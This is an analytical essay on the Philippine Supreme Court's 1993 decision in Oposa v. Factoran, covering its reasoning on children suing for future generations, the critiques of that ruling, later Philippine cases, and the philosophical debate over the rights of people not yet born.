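# Oposa v. Factoran and legal standing for future generations

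## The lawsuit and what the court ordered

*Oposa v. Factoran* is a decision of the Supreme Court of the Philippines about logging. A group of children, joined by their parents, sued the environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran, to make him cancel every existing timber licence. They said they were suing for themselves, the rest of their generation and "generations yet unborn". On 30 July 1993 the court ruled that they could. The case is named after the first plaintiffs listed, three children of Antonio Oposa, the lawyer who brought it. Environmental lawyers around the world have cited it since, usually as the case in which a country's highest court let living people sue on behalf of people not yet born.

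Its fame has rather outgrown its result. The decision cancelled no licence, and no trial followed it.

### Who may sue, and over what

Standing, or *locus standi*, is a particular person's entitlement to bring a particular claim before a court. It is separate from whether the claim has a legal basis, which requires a cause of action: a legal right of the plaintiff, a matching duty of the defendant, and an act or omission by which the defendant breaches that duty. If a builder wrecks a roof, a neighbour who saw it happen can describe a sound cause of action, but the neighbour has no standing because the claim belongs to the roof's owner.

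In a class suit, some members of a group sue on behalf of the whole group. Philippine procedure allowed one when the subject was of common interest to many people, there were too many of them to bring before the court, and those who did appear were numerous and representative enough to protect everyone's interests.

Courts differ a good deal in how strictly they limit standing. In the United States, a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete, personal injury that is actual or imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused it (causation), and that a favourable judgment would probably remedy it (redressability). The US Supreme Court set out the standard form of this test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* in 1992, a year before the Philippine decision. The court denied standing to conservationists who had travelled abroad to see endangered animals, because their intention to return "some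 day" did not show an imminent injury. Children complaining of forests that might be gone in ten years, a loss they would share with every other citizen, would have struggled to meet that test.

Philippine courts start from a similar rule. In *People v. Vera* (1937), the Supreme Court required a personal and substantial interest and a direct injury. But it has long considered itself free to relax the rule. In *Araneta v. Dinglasan* (1949), it set aside procedural objections because the questions were so important to the public. The 1987 Constitution then widened the courts' role by giving them the duty to decide whether any branch of government had gravely abused its discretion. The children's lawyer could therefore file what he called a taxpayers' class suit, on the ground that his clients were citizens entitled to use and enjoy the country's rainforest. US federal courts almost never grant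 standing to plaintiffs just because they are taxpayers.

### From the demand letter to the dismissal

On 2 March 1990 the plaintiffs served a final demand on Factoran to cancel all logging permits in the country. Oposa, who was a young lawyer working alone at the time, says in The Asia Foundation's podcast interview *To Save the Philippines’ Forests, He Sued for Future Generations* that he had given the secretary 15 days. He recalls that Factoran phoned him and, instead of cursing him, said the letter was good and told him to go ahead. Oposa now asks people to call the case "Oposa *with* Factoran".

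He then filed Civil Case No. 90-777 in the regional trial court at Makati, in Metro Manila. The plaintiffs were the children (43 of them, according to Philippine Collegian's *Law as a creative tool against environmental degradation*), their parents, and an environmental non-profit, the Philippine Ecological Network. They asked the court to make the secretary cancel all existing timber licence agreements and stop accepting, renewing or approving new ones. A timber licence agreement was a government permit to log a stated area, usually for 25 years. Oposa deliberately left the licence holders out of the suit, which caused him trouble three years later. He told The Asia Foundation that he did not want to "fight a herd of elephants". There were 92 licence holders, including some of the biggest companies in the country, backed by its top law firms.

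The plaintiffs alleged that twenty-five years earlier the Philippines had some 16 million hectares of rainforest, about 53 per cent of its land. According to their complaint, recent surveys had found only 850,000 hectares of virgin forest and about 3 million hectares of younger secondary forest, and Factoran's predecessors had licensed companies to log 3.89 million hectares. The plaintiffs put deforestation at about 200,000 hectares a year and claimed that at that rate the country would have no forest left by the end of the coming decade, "if not earlier".

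The two kinds of forest add up to 3.85 million hectares, so by the plaintiffs' figures the state had licensed about 40,000 hectares more forest than existed. If true, that is a striking fact about the licensing system. The forecast that the country would be bare of forest by 2000 is weaker. At 200,000 hectares a year, 3.85 million hectares would last a little over 19 years, nearly twice the decade alleged. The figures do justify alarm about virgin forest, since old growth would have lasted just over four years if loggers had cut nothing else.

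The plaintiffs alleged that a total of 3.89 million hectares was licensed for commercial logging, but they did not claim that all of it was old growth. *Warrior Lawyer Profile* (Plihal, 2021) and Philippine Collegian, which rounds the figure, make the licensing look worse than it was by describing the whole area as old growth.

The forest also did not disappear. Rainforest Journalism Fund puts forest cover at 6.4 million hectares just after the 1986 revolution, far above the complaint's total, and Daily Tribune (2026) reports 7.22 million hectares in the official statistics for 2022. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap. Official forest cover includes "open forest", where the canopy shades as little as a tenth of the ground. According to *Forest Protection in the Philippines*, a 2019 study from the government's policy research institute, open forest made up 4.6 million of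 the 6.84 million hectares standing in 2010, and closed forest only 1.9 million. A trial could have determined which count was right for the children's purposes.

There was no trial. On 22 June 1990 the government moved to dismiss the case on Factoran's behalf. It argued that the plaintiffs had no cause of action, since they pointed to no specific legal right, and that whether to permit logging was a political question, so people who wanted a ban should lobby Congress. On 18 July 1991 Judge Eriberto Rosario agreed with both arguments and added that cancelling the licences would impair contracts, which the constitution forbids.

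### The decision of 30 July 1993

Oposa petitioned the Supreme Court directly for certiorari, asking it to annul the dismissal on the ground that the judge had gravely abused his discretion. Justice Hilario Davide Jr. wrote the decision. Ten justices joined him, Justice Florentino Feliciano agreed only with the result, and three took no part.

The court first held that the case was a proper class suit, which the government had never disputed. It also let the children sue for later generations, on the basis of "intergenerational responsibility", the duty of each generation to preserve the environment for the next. It then found all the elements of a cause of action. The right was the people's right to "a balanced and healthful ecology" in Article II of the 1987 Constitution. The matching duty fell on the environment department, whose founding order and governing statute charged it with conserving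 the forests. The alleged breach was the granting of the licences. On the political question, the court said that the children were asking it to enforce policies the government had already written into law, not to make new ones.

The Supreme Court of the Philippines made no findings on the facts alleged in the complaint, because the case came to it on a motion to dismiss. When a defendant moves to dismiss for lack of a cause of action, the court takes every fact in the complaint as true and asks only whether, on those facts, it could grant what the plaintiff wants. The Supreme Court said the truth or falsity of the allegations was "beside the point". The plaintiffs had promised expert witnesses, photographs and film, but no judge ever saw this evidence tested. A later writer who cites the decision for the 850,000 hectares or the 200,000 a year is therefore relying on the plaintiffs' allegations.

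Davide wrote that the court was "amazed, if not shocked" by Judge Rosario's ruling on the contracts point, not least because the secretary had never raised the argument. The forestry code allowed the president to amend or rescind any licence when the national interest required it, and the court read that power into every licence the state had issued. It relied on its decision in *Tan v. Director of Forestry* (1983), which treats a timber licence as a permit to do something otherwise unlawful, not as a contract or property. The state grants the licence as a privilege and may withdraw it for the public good.

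The court added that the objection would fail even if licences were contracts. The constitution prohibits *laws* that impair contracts, and no law had yet cancelled any licences. If Congress passed such a law, it would be using the police power, the state's general power to regulate for health, safety and welfare, which overrides private contracts. The objection was even weaker for new licences, where there was no contract yet to impair, and for renewals, to which no holder had a right.

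The court granted the petition, set aside the dismissal of 18 July 1991, and said that the petitioners "may therefore amend their complaint" to add the licence holders as defendants. It ordered nothing else. Some retellings wrongly say that the court cancelled the licences or banned logging. The children could go on with their case, but on harder terms than before, because the court also said that it could not cancel a company's licence unless that company was a party to the case. It called the companies "indispensable parties". Although the court had ruled that the companies held no contract and no property, a company may have no right to keep its licence and still be entitled to a hearing before a court takes it away.

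Oposa told The Asia Foundation that "technically I lost", because the decision required him to refile against all the logging companies, "which of course I did not do". Dante Gatmaytan, a Filipino constitutional law professor and the decision's best-known critic, makes the same point with less humour, noting that the children never pursued the case they had won the right to bring.

### The logging ban and the fate of the licences

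Admirers of the case answer that the suit had worked before the Supreme Court ruled. Philippine Collegian reports that Factoran used the pending case as leverage to ban logging in all old-growth forest, and Plihal credits the present ban largely to Oposa.

On 3 May 1991, Factoran signed the Department of Environment and Natural Resources (DENR) *Administrative Order No. 24* (1991). The order prohibited logging in "old growth (virgin) forests" from 1 January 1992. DENR (1991) issued guidelines that July, and DENR (1992) confirmed the change in another order at the end of January 1992. Accounts that date the ban to 1992 use the day it took effect.

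Factoran signed the ban more than two years before the Supreme Court's decision, so the decision cannot have caused it. He also signed it eleven weeks before Judge Rosario dismissed the case, although Erik Jensen, a friend of Oposa's who appeared with him on the podcast, describes the ban as something Factoran salvaged from the suit after its dismissal. The suit itself may still have helped. It had been pending for about a year, and a minister who wanted to stop the cutting could well have found it useful to have forty-odd children suing him. But the evidence for this is mostly Oposa's recollection. Factoran's order does not mention the lawsuit and instead cites his department's mandate to manage forests sustainably and the recommendations of a national forestry master plan.

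The ban also fell well short of what the children had asked for, because it left the logging licences in place. From January 1992 companies were to cut in second-growth forest instead, except on steep slopes, above 1,000 metres, along stream banks and in various protected areas. Each licence holder had to submit an inventory of its second-growth timber or lose its right to continue. The ban thus directed logging into the 3 million hectares of secondary forest mentioned in the complaint.

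The number of licences then fell over some 25 years, although Philippine Collegian reports that the government reinstated at least five under President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo, who held office from 2001 to 2010. *Forest Protection in the Philippines* reports that the licensed area fell from 910 hectares in 2000 to 120 in 2016. These figures are almost certainly in thousands of hectares, since the 92 companies in the children's complaint had held about 42,000 hectares each on average. By 2016 two licences remained.

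The broadest restriction came from President Benigno Aquino III, whose *Executive Order No. 23* (2011) declared a moratorium on cutting timber in natural and residual forests throughout the country and barred the department from signing new logging agreements there. He justified it by the need to prevent floods and protect watersheds and biodiversity. The order required the department to review existing agreements and terminate only those whose holders had broken the rules at least twice or kept logging natural forest. Since then, according to Timber Trade Portal's *Legal framework*, companies may harvest only planted trees. *Enforcement and Legal Timber Trade Practices in the Philippines* (Kabigting, 2025) still lists the moratorium among the country's laws against illegal logging. The Forest Management Bureau's table *Log Production by Type of Timber License* shows no logs produced under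 timber licence agreements in 2020. Of the 822,048 cubic metres of logs the country produced that year, only 1,604 came from naturally grown trees.

The government also granted access to forests through contracts other than the timber licence agreement. From the 1990s it relied increasingly on these contracts, which it signed with companies and upland communities. Bulatlat's *After log ban Aquino should cancel all logging permits* (2011) reports that logging concessions of all kinds covered 1.4 million hectares in 2008. In 2025 the department merged the main types into a single renewable 25-year agreement. Replan (2025), in *Safeguarding Natural Forests under Sustainable Forest Land Management Agreement (SFLMA)*, warns that holders may lawfully turn natural forest into plantations and tree farms under this agreement, and that the department does not require a survey of what lives in a forest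 before signing.

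## How the court reasoned that children may sue for the unborn

Davide (1993), in *G.R. No. 101083*, the published text of the decision, dealt with the unborn in a single paragraph. He had just approved the class suit on the ground that every citizen of the Philippines had an interest in the forests. People not yet born are not citizens, and he did not simply add them to the class. He called their inclusion a "special and novel element" and wrote that the children's capacity to sue for them "can only be based on the concept of intergenerational responsibility". His argument from that concept runs roughly as follows:

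1. Under Article II, Section 16 of the constitution, the people have a right to a "balanced and healthful ecology" that follows nature's "rhythm and harmony".
2. That rhythm and harmony include managing forests and other resources so that future generations have fair access to them, as the present one does.
3. Every generation owes the next a duty to preserve them.
4. When the children assert their own right to a sound environment, they also perform that duty.
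5. So they may sue for themselves, for the rest of their generation and for the generations that follow.

### Text and assertion

The constitutional right rests on Section 16, which is an awkward basis because the drafters addressed it to the state and put it in the Declaration of Principles and State Policies, outside the Bill of Rights. Davide answered that the right was no less important for that, since it concerned self-preservation and was so basic that the constitution didn't need to state it. This argument goes rather too far, because no text would limit such a right.

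The claim about fair access comes from the Administrative Code of 1987, a general code on the organisation of government. Davide used it to explain what the constitution meant by "rhythm and harmony", and used Webster's dictionary to explain "nature". The code puts more weight on using natural resources than his paraphrase does. It obliges the state to ensure their "full exploration and development" as well as their conservation, and under it, future generations are to share access to exploring, developing and using them. Davide left the words about full exploration out of the standing passage, though he quoted the whole provision later. The full provision fits a policy of logging slowly enough to leave timber for later generations at least as well as it fits an end to logging.

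Davide cited no authority for the duty between generations, introducing it with "needless to say". He could have cited a 1977 presidential decree on environmental policy, which refers to each generation's responsibilities as "trustee and guardian of the environment for succeeding generations". He quoted those words later, but for another purpose. Another section of the decree, quoted by Butac, Estrada and colleagues (2025), makes it each individual's duty to help preserve the environment. The duty is therefore better founded than he made it look. His wording is inconsistent, however, because he states a duty that each generation owes to the *next* and then lets the children sue for all the generations to come.

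The weakest step is from owing later generations a duty to representing them in court. Davide begins it with "Put a little differently", as if he were rephrasing, but the claim is new. Someone who owes a neighbour a fence performs the duty by building it, and does not gain authority to sue other people in the neighbour's name. A trustee, however, owes duties to the beneficiaries and may also go to court for them, so the decree's word "trustee" would have given the step a recognised legal form. The plaintiffs had alleged a trust, but they said the trustee was the environment secretary, who held the forests for the children and later generations. That would explain why someone could sue him, but not why the children could sue for the unborn.

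### The legal position of the unborn

Davide never settled whether the unborn hold rights themselves or merely benefit from a duty that the state owes to people now alive. If they hold rights, the state owes its duty to them, and the children act as their representatives.

Davide's wording leans towards treating future generations as already holding the right. He wrote of the right of the petitioners "(and all those they represent)", and of protecting that right for the generations to come. But the second phrase could just as well describe a right that people acquire at birth, and philosophical doubts aside, Philippine law leaves little room for an earlier one. Leonen (2015), writing separately in a later case, *Resident Marine Mammals of the Protected Seascape Tañon Strait v. Angelo Reyes*, set out the provisions that stand in the way, none of which Davide discussed. Under the Civil Code,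 birth determines legal personality. The code treats a conceived child as born for purposes favourable to it, provided it is later born, but makes no such allowance for a child not yet conceived. Under the rules of civil procedure, only natural persons, juridical persons such as companies, and entities that the law specifically authorises may be parties to a case.

In his separate opinion, Justice Feliciano of the Philippine Supreme Court preferred the more modest reading. He observed that the class seemed to include everyone living in the country "whether now or in the future". It therefore appeared to him that anyone who could expect to benefit from what the plaintiffs wanted had standing, which he called a "beneficiaries' right of action". His reading is the simplest explanation of the result, because the children could sue as people who stood to benefit, without any judge having to decide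 the legal status of the unborn. It also makes the decision's most famous paragraph largely unnecessary.

### Whether the ruling on the unborn was necessary

Dante Gatmaytan has been making a version of that complaint since 2003. He argues that the standing passage is an obiter dictum, a remark that was not needed to decide the case and does not bind later courts. Factoran's motion to dismiss had not contested standing, and Davide acknowledged that the class suit was undisputed before ruling on it. *The end of cute*, a 2015 blog post by Gatmaytan, repeats that the ruling was "never doctrinal".

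The objection works against the unborn but not against the children. In the Philippines, a defendant's silence does not waive the requirement of standing. The Supreme Court later held in *Lozano v. Nograles* that this requirement follows from the constitution, which confines judges to actual controversies over enforceable rights. The court in *Oposa* therefore had good reason to look for at least one plaintiff with standing before reaching the merits. It found forty-odd when it ruled that the children could sue for themselves. That settled the question of standing, so the further ruling that they could also sue for the unborn resolved no open question.

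Gatmaytan also argues that the result would have been the same if the children had invoked only their own right. The complaint supports him, because its cause of action is complete without the reference to "generations yet unborn". The plaintiffs expected the forests to vanish well within the children's lifetimes, and they alleged that the adults among them were already suffering from the damage. They asked for one remedy on everyone's behalf, an end to the licences.

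The court could also take future generations into account without unborn plaintiffs. In *Felipe Ysmael*, a 1990 ruling on timber licences, it had already spoken of the need to ensure that future generations of Filipinos survive "in a viable environment". Gatmaytan quotes the passage in an earlier article, *Artificial Judicial Environmental Activism* (Gatmaytan-Magno, 2007).

He allows an exception, though it did not arise in the 1993 case. The unborn would make a difference if plaintiffs asked for more on their behalf, for instance because a court had to weigh the effects of present conduct over time. Suppose a company buries waste in containers that will hold for two hundred years and then leak. No living person would be injured, so the matter could reach court only if plaintiffs had a right to sue for the unborn.

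Defenders of the decision concede that it had minimal practical effect. They reply that judges also have a duty to interpret unclear law, and that a ruling has value if it advances the law for the public good, whatever the plaintiffs gain from it. This fairly describes a supreme court's role. But the clearest legal advance in *Oposa* was the rule that people can enforce Section 16 in court without waiting for Congress to fill in the details. That rule concerns the cause of action, and the children could have won it by suing only for themselves. The defence therefore supports the decision as a whole much better than it supports the paragraph about the unborn.

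### Feliciano's separate opinion

Feliciano was worried about the enforceable right. He voted for the children and called the case one of the most important in years, but he thought the right was too general for a judge to decide anything with it. He agreed that it was fundamental but said that calling it "specific", as Davide had, did "excessive violence to language". He listed some of the claims that would fit under it, including claims over factory smoke and car exhaust, sewage in rivers, dynamite fishing, slash-and-burn farming, unrestored strip mines, and the loss of species. He thought the executive order and statutes on which Davide relied were policy statements just as broad. The Philippine Environment Code of 1977 was more detailed, but neither the plaintiffs nor the court had pointed to any provision in it. Its drafters had assigned each subject to a government agency and apparently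 did not expect private citizens to enforce it.

Feliciano gave two reasons for wanting a narrower right. First, defendants cannot defend themselves properly against a right that nobody has defined in workable terms. Second, a judge with no definite rule to apply would fall back on the constitutional test of "grave abuse of discretion", which another justice had called "a very elastic phrase" in a textbook that Davide himself quoted. Feliciano thought a vague right and a vague test together would propel the courts into "the uncharted ocean of social and economic policy making", where they had no special competence. He wanted the legislature and the executive to have a real chance to set standards first.

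The plaintiffs alleged that a balanced ecology requires forest on 54 per cent of the country's land, and that rainforest had covered roughly 53 per cent of it twenty-five years earlier. By their own standard, the country was already slightly out of balance before the losses they were complaining about. A judge asked to decide whether 54 per cent was right, or whether 40 would do, would have been setting national land policy.

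Davide's answer, that the court was only enforcing existing policy, rested mainly on the environment department's mandate. But that mandate covered developing and licensing natural resources as well as conserving them, so licensing logging was part of the department's job, and the mandate did not specify how much was too much. The plaintiffs alleged that the secretary had licensed a larger area for logging than there was forest available. That allegation would have met Feliciano's concern better, because a judge could have tested it by comparing the two areas.

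Feliciano could join the result because he read the decision narrowly. He thought a more specific right might well exist in Philippine law, and that the trial judge should have let the plaintiffs try to show it. The licence holders could then have disputed that right, its connection to the secretary's actions, and the remedy. The plaintiffs never went back to trial, so they never had to name such a right.

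He also noted that the court had not said whether people using this new right of action must first take their complaint to administrative agencies. Ten years later, in *Bangus Fry Fisherfolk v. Lanzanas* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a suit because the plaintiffs should have appealed to the environment secretary first. The plaintiffs, members of a fishing community, had sued to stop the National Power Corporation from building a mooring for a power barge in Minolo Cove, a breeding ground for milkfish.

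Gatmaytan-Magno counts the fishing community's case among four rulings that, in his view, make *Oposa* an aberration in generally unsympathetic case law. In another, from 2002, the court held that a sports complex in Davao City needed no environmental review because it did not resemble anything on an official list from 1981. Four rulings are a small sample, and one, from 1991, is older than *Oposa*. He also acknowledges decisions that went the other way, such as *Tano v. Socrates* (1997), in which the court upheld local ordinances protecting fish and corals. Still, the fishing community's case is hard to reconcile with the idea that *Oposa* had opened the courts to anyone whose environment was threatened.

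### The 2010 Rules and the dolphins of Tañon Strait

In 2010 the Supreme Court issued its Rules of Procedure for Environmental Cases. These created a "citizen suit", in which any Filipino citizen may sue "in representation of others, including minors or generations yet unborn" to enforce rights or obligations under environmental laws. Whether Davide's paragraph is binding or obiter dictum now matters much less, because plaintiffs can rely on the rule instead.

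The rule also safeguards people who are absent from the case. When someone files a citizen suit, the judge issues an order describing the claim and gives interested parties fifteen days to say they want to intervene. The plaintiff may publish the order in a newspaper or send copies to the affected *barangays*, the smallest units of local government. This is a sensible protection for living people, but the unborn cannot respond to the order themselves.

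*Resident Marine Mammals v. Reyes* (2015) was the first case in which the court had to say what the rule meant for more unusual plaintiffs. The government had allowed a Japanese company, JAPEX, to explore and drill for petroleum in Tañon Strait, a protected seascape between the islands of Negros and Cebu. One petition was filed in the name of the strait's whales, dolphins and porpoises, with two women acting as their guardians and citing *Oposa*. Local fishermen filed another in their own name and that of present and future generations of Filipinos. In the main opinion, *G.R. No. 180771*, Leonardo-De Castro (2015) avoided deciding whether animals can sue. She wrote that the new rules had "eliminated" the need because any citizen could now sue as a steward of nature. ELAW's case summary, *Resident Marine Mammals of the Protected Seascape Tañon Strait*, notes that the court declined to extend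 standing beyond natural and juridical persons. The court recognised the two women's own standing and held the petroleum contract unlawful, although the parties had already ended it in 2008.

Gatmaytan took this as proof that he had been right. He argued that living petitioners make the unborn superfluous, just as human petitioners make the dolphins superfluous. That inference holds wherever living people are also harmed, but not for waste that leaks in two hundred years, where a citizen could rely only on the rule's words "generations yet unborn". His claim that litigators have never invoked the *Oposa* ruling on standing is also too strong, since the dolphins' guardians had just done so.

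### Leonen's objections

Leonen agreed with the outcome in *Resident Marine Mammals* but thought that suits for the unborn were dangerous. A final judgment in a representative suit binds the people represented, who cannot bring the same claim again (*res judicata*). A self-appointed representative can therefore lose the case for the unborn by making arguments they never chose. The unborn may also have conflicting interests, and choosing between those interests is closer to politics than to law. Nobody can find out what they would want, so a court is likely to oversimplify the issue. Leonen had written in an earlier case, *Arigo v. Swift*, that such suits reduce "the autonomy of our children and our children's children".

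The danger of binding the unborn to a judgment is real if they are right-holders whom the children represent, a question Davide left open. If they merely benefit from the suit, they are not parties, and it is hard to see why losing it should bind them. The argument from autonomy is weaker, because doing nothing also decides for later people. If nobody sues and a company fells an old forest, later people have no more say in that than in a lawsuit, and a judgment that saves the forest at least leaves them able to cut it down. Leonen is more persuasive about cases in which saving one thing for later people deprives them of another, such as the income from a petroleum field.

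He would allow suits for the unborn, at best, under four conditions:

- there is a clear legal basis for a representative suit;
- the concerns are actual ones and rest on an existing legal right;
- no countervailing interests are possible among the people represented or those yet to be born;
- a catastrophe is so imminent that the court must act at once.

Hardly any case could meet these conditions. Among millions of people, a conflict of interest is always *possible*. An imminent catastrophe threatens the living, who can sue for themselves, so the last condition would limit the doctrine to cases where it is unnecessary. Leonen added that it would be better still to abandon the precedent altogether. Yet he accepted the fishermen of Tañon Strait as representatives of present and future generations, on the ground that the exploration had reduced their own catch.

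### The Carless People of the Philippines

In *Segovia v. Climate Change Commission* the court accepted that the petitioners had standing but dismissed their petition. The petitioners were the "Carless People of the Philippines", who by their own count made up 98 per cent of the population; a group of children suing through their parents for the "Children of the Future"; and some car owners who would rather not have cars. They relied on an executive order under which "those who have less in wheels must have more in road". They asked the court to have every road in the country divided lengthwise, with one half for pavements and bicycles and the other for Filipino-made transport vehicles, and to make cabinet officials halve their fuel consumption.

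The government objected that the petitioners spoke for an amorphous group and had no concrete injury. In *G.R. No. 211010* (Caguioa, 2017), the court sided with the petitioners on standing because the 2010 Rules had relaxed the requirements, but it rejected both of the orders they had asked for.

One was a writ of *kalikasan* (the Filipino word for nature), which the 2010 Rules provide for environmental damage grave enough to harm people in two or more cities or provinces. An applicant may seek it on behalf of the inhabitants affected, but must show that someone has broken, or is about to break, a law, rule or regulation. The petitioners had repeatedly invoked the constitutional right, but that was not enough. The national air quality report they submitted also weakened their case, because it showed that particulate pollution had fallen between 2004 and 2007, though it was still above the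 guideline. To win, petitioners now needed something very like the specific legal right Feliciano had asked for in 1993.

The other was a writ of continuing mandamus, which orders officials to carry out a legal duty and stays in force until they have done so. It does not let a court tell officials how to use their discretion, and nothing in the executive order required anyone to divide roads in half. Velasco (2017), in *G.R. No. 211010*, a concurring opinion, would have let a court order the government to apply the road-sharing principle in whatever way it thought best, but he conceded that the government had not unlawfully neglected the principle.

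Leonen's opinion in *Segovia* was blunter than his earlier ones. He called the *Oposa* doctrine "flawed" and denied that the petitioners had standing as representatives, partly because some of the people they claimed to represent did not exist and nobody could have consulted them. The majority did not follow him. But Caguioa also held that only a person personally aggrieved by the unlawful act or neglect can obtain a continuing mandamus. An unborn person cannot meet that test, so anyone seeking this order for the sake of future generations needs a living plaintiff who has been personally injured.

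## Whether people who do not yet exist can have enforceable rights

Davide let the children sue for the unborn without deciding whether the unborn hold any rights. Many lawyers and philosophers think they cannot, and their argument, the non-existence objection, is short:

1. Every right belongs to someone.
2. People whom nobody has yet conceived do not exist.
3. So they have no rights now.
4. A court can enforce a right only if someone has it now.
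5. So no court can enforce a right of people who do not yet exist.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave an influential reply in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974). He thought that any being that could have interests could have rights. He pointed out that American law, like the Philippine Civil Code, already protects a child in the womb if it is later born. If someone negligently injures that child, for instance, it can sue after birth. Feinberg called such rights "placeholders or reservations" for the ones the child will hold later.

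Feinberg extended the idea to remote generations. Whoever lives here in five hundred years will want living space, fertile soil and fresh air, and people alive now can spoil all of these. He thought we can be about as sure that there will be a posterity as that a particular pregnancy will end in a birth, so what really troubles us is not knowing who these people will be. But he argued that this ignorance does not cancel a duty, just as we have a duty not to throw bombs at shadowy human figures in the distance even if we don't know who they are or how many there are.

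Feinberg conceded more to the objection than his conclusion suggests, accepting that future generations have no actual interests at present and making their rights contingent on their coming into existence. His reply shows that we can have duties now because of interests that will exist later. It does not answer the fourth premise, because a court still needs a legal rule that lets somebody act on a contingent right before its condition is met. The law has such rules for the child in the womb, but it is wary of going much further. Feinberg quotes a jurisprudence textbook on the rule that nobody may leave a fortune to accumulate for a hundred years and then go to their descendants, because that would keep too much property from the living for too long.

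Feinberg imagined everyone on Earth freely agreeing to have no more children. He thought the end of the species would be a tragedy but would violate nobody's rights, since the people who might have complained would never exist.

### The non-identity problem

Feinberg assumed that we can affect the interests of later people "for better or worse". The British philosopher Derek Parfit identified a problem with this assumption in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change who meets whom and when people have children, and therefore who is born.

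Suppose Factoran's department keeps the logging licences running. A man moves to a logging town for work and marries a woman he meets there. In 2060 their granddaughter lives below a hillside stripped by logging, and her house floods every year. If the department had banned logging, her grandfather would have stayed at home and she would never have been born. Effects like this spread through the population, and after enough generations nobody then alive would have existed under the ban. If the granddaughter's life is worth living despite the floods, the logging has not made her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

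This is a problem for a lawsuit, because plaintiffs usually claim that the defendant left them worse off. It also complicates the remedy. If a court bans logging in the granddaughter's name, other people will be born and enjoy the forest in her place. An American judge applying the redressability test would have to conclude that the order prevents her existence rather than repairing her injury. The children in *Oposa* do not face this problem, because they were already alive when they sued.

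Parfit still thought there was a strong reason to avoid a future in which people live worse lives, but it could not be that we had made those particular people worse off. Defenders of rights instead treat the right as a minimum standard, and a right to a "balanced and healthful ecology" looks like one. The state breaches it if the granddaughter has to live with less, whatever would have happened otherwise, so she has a valid complaint. The odd result is that the state could have respected her right only by ensuring that she never existed.

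### Generations as right-holders

Edith Brown Weiss, an American scholar of international law, argued that the rights belong to generations as groups, so it does not matter who their members turn out to be. In her book *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989), she wrote that each generation receives the Earth in trust and must conserve its quality, the options it offers and access to it. Pinto e Netto (2026), in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, reads the book as mainly a theory of what the living owe, and thinks any rights in it merely reflect those duties.

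Group rights avoid Parfit's problem, because the Philippines will have a population in 2060 under either policy, and that population will have less forest if logging continues. But a group that has no members yet does not exist either, so the non-existence objection applies to it as well. It is also unclear why the group's complaint should count if none of its members has one. The groups also lack clear boundaries, since babies are born every second, and as Pinto e Netto points out, people born in ten years may need different things from people born in a hundred.

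Feinberg thought that a company or a state can hold rights because it has rules that define offices and living people who fill them. The generation of 2060 has neither. A people, on the other hand, exists now and includes its later members as they are born. Cynthia Houniuhi, a campaigner from Solomon Islands, told the International Court of Justice in December 2024 that her people's land is a place where past, present and future generations converge. Pinto e Netto takes such statements to describe one continuing community, whose future members are not a separate class with claims against the present ones.

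This is a better version of the group theory, and it fits the Philippine constitution, which gives "the people" the right to a balanced ecology. But a people that exists now can hold that right without unborn plaintiffs. It also elects representatives to Congress, where the government's lawyers had told the children to take their case.

### Who speaks for the unborn

People who do not yet exist cannot vote, and someone has to volunteer to represent them in court. In *Juliana v. United States*, an American climate case, the plaintiffs included "future generations", with the climate scientist James Hansen as their guardian. Neither Hansen nor the children who sued on behalf of future generations in *Oposa* had been chosen by the people they represented.

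Suppose a logger's daughter had sued in the same Makati court on behalf of the same unborn people, asking the judge to keep the logging licences in force so that she could pass on a town with wages, a road and a school. Like the Oposa plaintiffs, she would be a citizen and a child, and she would owe the next generation whatever duty they owed it. She could also quote the Administrative Code on future generations' share in developing and using natural resources.

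The class suit rule, which requires representative plaintiffs, would help a little. The judge could use it to reject a child whom a logging company had recruited to lose the case, or could notice that the two children want opposite things and hear both of them. But the judge could not use the rule to decide which child is right. A judge decides whether a plaintiff represents a class adequately by comparing the plaintiff's interests with those of the class, and here the judge would know the interests of the class mainly from the rival plaintiffs. Courts often discover a bad representative because living members of the class object, which unborn members cannot do.

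Courts in common-law countries appoint guardians for unborn beneficiaries of family trusts. This works fairly well because the trust deed sets out what the beneficiaries should get, but no such document exists for a forest. Pinto e Netto adds that we cannot know whether future people will be rich or poor, or what they will think a dignified life requires. In an earlier Verfassungsblog essay, *The Struggle Is Now* (2025), she asked what legal interest an unborn child in Sweden could share with one in Guinea, though she accepted that it might make sense to group people when the survival of the planet is at stake.

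That exception suggests that a spokesperson is easier to justify the more basic the interest is. Almost anyone will want breathable air, and later Filipinos would probably want some old forest left. The children's claim that forest must cover 54 per cent of the country is harder to justify, since the logger's daughter could reasonably say that later people would prefer 45 per cent and better schools.

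### Suing in the name of the unborn

Pinto e Netto reads *Oposa* narrowly, as permission for living children to act for later generations rather than as a clear grant of rights to those generations. Colombia's Supreme Court went further in a 2018 case about Amazon deforestation. Gallarati (2023) reports in *The Future Rights of Present Generations* that the court based the rights of future generations on solidarity within the human species and on the intrinsic value of nature. It also ordered the government, by Gallarati's account, to draw up an action plan and an "intergenerational pact". Yet the plaintiffs, who were between 7 and 25 years old, had complained of threats to their own life, health and environment.

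Writers often cite *Rabab Ali v. Federation of Pakistan* alongside *Oposa*. In that case, a seven-year-old girl challenged her government's climate and coal policies on behalf of herself and future generations. In 2016 Pakistan's Supreme Court allowed her petition to proceed after its registrar had refused it. The court did not rule in that decision that future generations have rights, so the case adds little to *Oposa*.

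*Juliana* was the most prominent attempt to bring such a claim in the United States. Twenty-one young people argued that the federal government had violated their constitutional rights by promoting fossil fuels. In *Juliana, et al v United States of America, et al* (2016), Judge Ann Aiken of the federal district court in Oregon refused to dismiss the case. She held that there is a fundamental right to "a climate system capable of sustaining human life", and cited *Oposa* for comparison, repeating Davide's warning that later generations might inherit only "parched earth". She cited *Oposa* again for the idea that some rights are older than any constitution. There she described the right to a balanced ecology as belonging to future generations, whereas the Philippine constitution gives it to the people.

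In *Juliana v. United States*, Judge Ann Aiken declined to rule on the government's challenge to the standing of future generations, and she did not use *Oposa* to decide who could sue. A federal court needs only one plaintiff with standing, and she had found that the young people qualified. One of them, a thirteen-year-old from Louisiana, had stepped out of bed into ankle-deep floodwater. The Philippine court could also have decided standing in 1993 on the basis of the living children alone.

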